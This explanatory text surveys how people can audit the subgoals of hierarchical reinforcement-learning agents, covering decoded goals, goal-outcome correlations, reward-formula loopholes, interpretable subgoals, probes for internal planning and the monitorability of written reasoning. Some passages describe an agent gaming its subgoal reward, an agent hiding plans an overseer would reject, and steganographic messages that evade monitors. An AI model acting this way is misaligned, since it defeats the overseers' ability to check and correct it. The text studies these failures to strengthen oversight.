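A picture can leave out part of the goal. For a simulated walking robot, the decoded goals showed it leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the underlying vectors probably specified a high forward speed as well, which a still image can't show. Two goals could therefore produce the same picture even if one led a robot to approach a person slowly and the other at full speed.

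A picture can also contain details that the low-level policy ignores. In a three-dimensional game where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, it reached the objects whatever wall textures the goal showed. In another game, the goals showed an animation that played whenever the agent collected a reward object and jumped to a new place. A reader who didn't know what triggered the animation couldn't tell from the picture that the agent was looking for an object.

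The record of subgoals can also leave out more of the agent's behaviour as the low-level policy improves. In the ant maze, Director's high-level policy chose fewer intermediate goals as training went on, because the low-level policy could reach more distant ones. When a task was easy for the low-level policy, the high-level policy often specified only the result, such as the higher score in *Pong*.

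Reading all the possible goals in advance is impractical. Director's high-level policy chooses each goal from about 16.8 million codes, and looking at each for one second would take 194 days without a break. An auditor can't assume that most codes are unused, because the autoencoder's training objective encourages it to use them all.

Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 codes at random and finds nothing harmful. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the codes are harmful, but 0.1% is still almost 17,000 codes. Checking the codes the agent selects would be more useful, but those depend on the situations it meets. The auditor would also have to freeze the agent first, because the meaning of a code can change during training.

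Hafner and colleagues say that decoded goals may help people investigate failures afterwards, and may allow intervention in some situations if a person or an automated monitor can watch the goals. They did not test either use, and they note that Director does not directly address safety.

### When behaviour does not match the subgoal

Even a perfectly clear subgoal may not match what the agent does next. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) measured this mismatch in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, using a simulated robot arm that pushed objects around a table. Their agent has no high-level policy and practises reaching goals that it samples itself, so the experiment tests only how well a low-level policy follows the goals it receives.

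Weakly-supervised control (WSC) starts with pairs of images labeled to show, for example, which one has a door open wider. A network learns from these labels to represent each feature with a separate number. The user chooses which features matter, and the agent learns to bring the numbers for those features to their goal values.

After training, Lee and colleagues ran the policy with many different goals and compared each goal with the object's final position. They did the same for SkewFit, a method that learns its representation without labels. A correlation of 1 means that the goal and the final position lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The margins are 95% confidence intervals from five runs:

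| Objects on the table | Coordinate of the target object | SkewFit | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 1 | y | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| 2 | x | 0.59 ± 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.37 |
| 2 | y | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | x | 0.44 ± 1.05 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| 3 | y | 0.38 ± 1.44 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |

With one object, WSC's goals predicted the result well. With three, the correlation was 0.78, so the goal accounted for only about 61% of the variation in the object's final x-coordinate (0.78² ≈ 0.61). SkewFit's correlations were lower, but with two or three objects its margins were so wide that the averages are not very informative.

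Most of WSC's gap in the three-object task seems to come from the agent's behaviour rather than its representation. On test images, the network's value for the target's x-coordinate had a 0.96 correlation with the true coordinate. A person could therefore have read the goal quite accurately and still predicted poorly where the object would end up.

Correlation can also miss errors. If a policy always moved the object exactly half as far as its goal specified, the correlation would still be 1. An audit should therefore also measure the distance between the goal and the outcome. In the tasks with several objects, Lee and colleagues measured success only by the target's position and treated the other objects as distractions. If one of those were a glass, the robot could knock it off the table and still be counted as successful.

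Labels make goals easier to read, but they have to be fairly accurate. In the simulated tasks, about 1,024 labelled pairs were enough for a good representation. When 5% of the labels were wrong, correlations between the representation and the true features were around 0.8, but with 10% wrong they fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. When a person labelled photographs of a real robot arm with five blocks, the correlations for the red block's two coordinates were 0.75 and 0.72. That test covered only the representation, so it doesn't show whether a real robot would follow the goals.

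### Earning the subgoal reward the wrong way

A low-level policy can also earn its subgoal reward without doing what people intended. Amodei and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess under a rug. If the robot's subgoal is an image of a clean floor, hiding the mess earns the same reward as removing it. Under reward hiding, the low-level policy receives no other reward that might favour removing it. Decoding the subgoal wouldn't reveal the problem, because the decoded image would show a clean floor either way.

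Amodei and colleagues point out that the lower levels of a hierarchy may not serve the top level's real goals, just as the top level may not serve people's. The oversight problem can therefore also arise between the levels of the hierarchy.

The formula for the subgoal reward can create similar loopholes. Hafner and colleagues considered cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the state and the goal. With the goal (3, 4), the state (0.03, 0.04) would earn the full reward of 1, although it is far from the goal. A low-level policy could stay near zero, where a tiny movement in the right direction would satisfy any new goal.

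Dividing by only the goal's length has the opposite problem: it rewards the low-level policy for overshooting. The state (6, 8) would earn 2, twice as much as matching the goal exactly. Director's formula avoids both problems, giving the state near zero only 0.01 and the overshooting state 0.5.

However, when Hafner and colleagues compared several formulas, those that encouraged overshooting also performed well across their tasks. A high task score is therefore poor evidence that the low-level policy is matching its goals, so an auditor has to compare the goals with the outcomes directly.

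### Changing a subgoal to test it

A subgoal can also match an agent's behaviour without controlling it. For example, a low-level policy that receives the task's reward as well as the subgoal reward might learn to walk to the exit whatever its subgoal is. If the high-level policy also selects the exit, the recorded subgoal will appear to explain the behaviour. An auditor can test this by returning the agent to the same starting state, giving it a different subgoal and checking whether it goes somewhere else.

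Lee and colleagues did this with WSC. They kept the starting positions of the object and the robot's gripper fixed, varied the two numbers in the goal and traced the object's path. Changing one number moved the object along the x-axis, and changing the other moved it along the y-axis. This is better evidence that the goals control the behaviour than a record of goals and outcomes would be. The controllers Kobayashi and colleagues used to steer a sequence model towards chosen subgoals provide the same kind of evidence.

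The number of runs this test needs grows quickly as goals contain more numbers. Trying ten values for each of two numbers takes 100 runs from one starting position. The codes in Kobayashi and colleagues' model have eight numbers, so the same test would take 100 million runs. Auditors can therefore test only a sample of goals, and a goal that works from one starting position may fail from another.

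### Subgoals that people can read by design

Some researchers avoid latent goals altogether. In *A Novel Approach to Curiosity and Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Interpretable Sub-Goals* (van Rossum, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021), the agent moves around a grid and usually sees 25 squares at a time. Each subgoal is to make one of these squares contain a particular object. If each square could have ten possible values, there would be 250 subgoals, few enough for a person to read them all.

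In one example, the agent has to get a key, unlock a door and reach a green square in the next room. Its first subgoal is for its own square to contain the yellow key, which means picking up the key. Its second is for the square in front of it to contain the locked door, and its third is for its own square to be the green one. A person can easily follow these subgoals, but none of them mentions unlocking the door, which is left to the low-level policy. A record of the subgoals therefore leaves out one of the main steps.

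The design also encourages the high-level policy to choose subgoals that match what earns the reward. When the agent receives a task reward r, the high-level policy receives

r × (v + β)/(1 + β),

where v is 1 if the agent has achieved its subgoal at that moment and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.25, a task reward of 1 counts in full if the subgoal matches the situation, but as only 0.2 if it doesn't. The high-level policy therefore loses reward if it names one objective while the agent succeeds by doing something else.

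In the largest grid, the agent's average reward was 0.92, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for two other exploration methods and 0 for an ordinary flat agent. In the 8 × 8 grid, the flat agent did better, averaging 0.94 compared with the new agent's 0.88. The new agent also received a reward for curiosity, so the results don't isolate the effect of its subgoals. Van Rossum and colleagues say their method is limited to discrete observations and simple dynamics. It would be much harder to use with a camera, because a subgoal for a single pixel would mean little to a person.

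In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, Demin and Ponomaryov (2022) made the whole agent readable. Their agent collects items on a 25 × 25 grid. It can pick up a type-2 item only after a type-1 item, and a type-3 item only after a type-2 item. It learns rules such as "if a type-1 item is on the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front of it", estimates each rule's probability from experience, and joins the rules into plans.

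At first, the plan for picking up a type-3 item often fails because the agent may not have a type-2 item yet. The algorithm looks for earlier achievements that make its plans more reliable. Suppose the plan works 30% of the time overall but 90% of the time when the agent already has a type-2 item. The gain of 60 percentage points exceeds the algorithm's threshold of 20, so getting a type-2 item becomes a subgoal. The agent adds this condition to its rules and can then look for subgoals of the new subgoal.

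A person can read what each subgoal means and check how reliable the agent's plans are. If a plan has two rules with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the agent multiplies them and rates the plan at 0.72. An auditor can compare this figure with how often the plan has worked. This is useful because the agent may join steps it has never tried in sequence.

Demin and Ponomaryov reported that they could confirm, by reading the policies, that the agent had found optimal ones after its first round of learning. This was an informal check, not a proof, but it let them inspect the agent's complete plans, which Director's decoded images don't allow.

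The trade-off is a much narrower range of tasks. Demin and Ponomaryov call their results preliminary, and they tested at most three types of item. Their agent can't handle subgoals that conflict or that can be undone, such as holding a key it could drop. When no useful item is within range of its sensors, it moves at random, so there is no plan to read. Rules it learns in an unusual part of the grid can also remain misleading for a long time. GARA's regions, which people can draw on a map, similarly depend on observations that people already understand.

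### Plans inside agents without a hierarchy

A flat agent has no explicit subgoals to read, but it may still form plans internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied this in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. The agent was a neural network with no built-in planner or separate high-level policy.

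Bush and colleagues used linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These predictions formed a map of the agent's planned route. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different route, this influenced what the agent did, so the plan was part of how the agent chose its actions.

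This kind of audit depends on knowing which features to look for. In Sokoban, people can guess that future movements and pushes matter, and can label them by recording what the agent later does. A probe for those features would not detect a plan based on a feature nobody had considered.

The result also makes hierarchical agents harder to audit. If an ordinary network can form plans internally, a low-level policy might do so too. The displayed subgoal might be to reach the next room, while the policy internally plans a route that an overseer would reject. Training a flat policy on a hierarchical agent's experience would remove the explicit subgoals, but not necessarily the planning.

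### Agents that write down their reasoning

Language-model agents can describe their subgoals in ordinary sentences, so people don't need a decoder or a probe to read them. But these descriptions are useful for an audit only if they reveal what the agent will do. "Monitorability" is how well an observer can detect important features of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to break a rule, from its written reasoning or other outputs. It may differ between models, so auditors need to retest their methods on each new model, even if its reasoning still looks clear.

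Training a model to write more readable reasoning might not make the model easier to monitor. Critch and Krueger warn that selecting messages that satisfy people, instead of messages that help them understand the system accurately, could accidentally produce deceptive messages. They also worry about steganography, in which a message that looks ordinary to people contains hidden information for another system. A better test is to ask people to predict the agent's next actions from its reasoning, then compare their predictions with what it does.

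### Checks before and after deployment

The timing of a check determines whether it can prevent harm or only explain it:

| Check | When people can do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read every possible subgoal | Before deployment, if the list is short and fixed | What the agent does on the way to each subgoal |
| Compare subgoals with outcomes | Before deployment, in tests | Situations that the tests leave out |
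| Change a subgoal and repeat the run | Before deployment, if the starting state can be restored | Subgoals and starting states outside the sample |
| Watch the subgoals as the agent acts | During deployment | Harm that happens before anyone can react |
| Decode a log of past subgoals | After a failure | The first occurrence of the failure |

Testing before deployment can easily miss rare failures. If a subgoal causes harm once in every 10,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will all pass without harm. If the agent keeps discovering subgoals after deployment, the tests don't cover the new ones.

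Developers can also fit a system to the tests they know about. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend withholding some verification criteria from the people who design a high-stakes system. For subgoals, an independent auditor could keep some starting states and replacement subgoals secret until the final test.

To investigate a failure, investigators need a log of the agent's observations and actions as well as its subgoals, so that they can find out whether it pursued the subgoals properly. If the subgoals are latent vectors, investigators also need the version of the decoder from the time of the failure, because a later version might turn the same vector into a different picture.

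Someone also has to read the reports, and Critch and Krueger warn that organisations may assign too few people to interpret them, either to work faster or to avoid accountability. Better reporting would then improve the systems' capabilities more than their safety.
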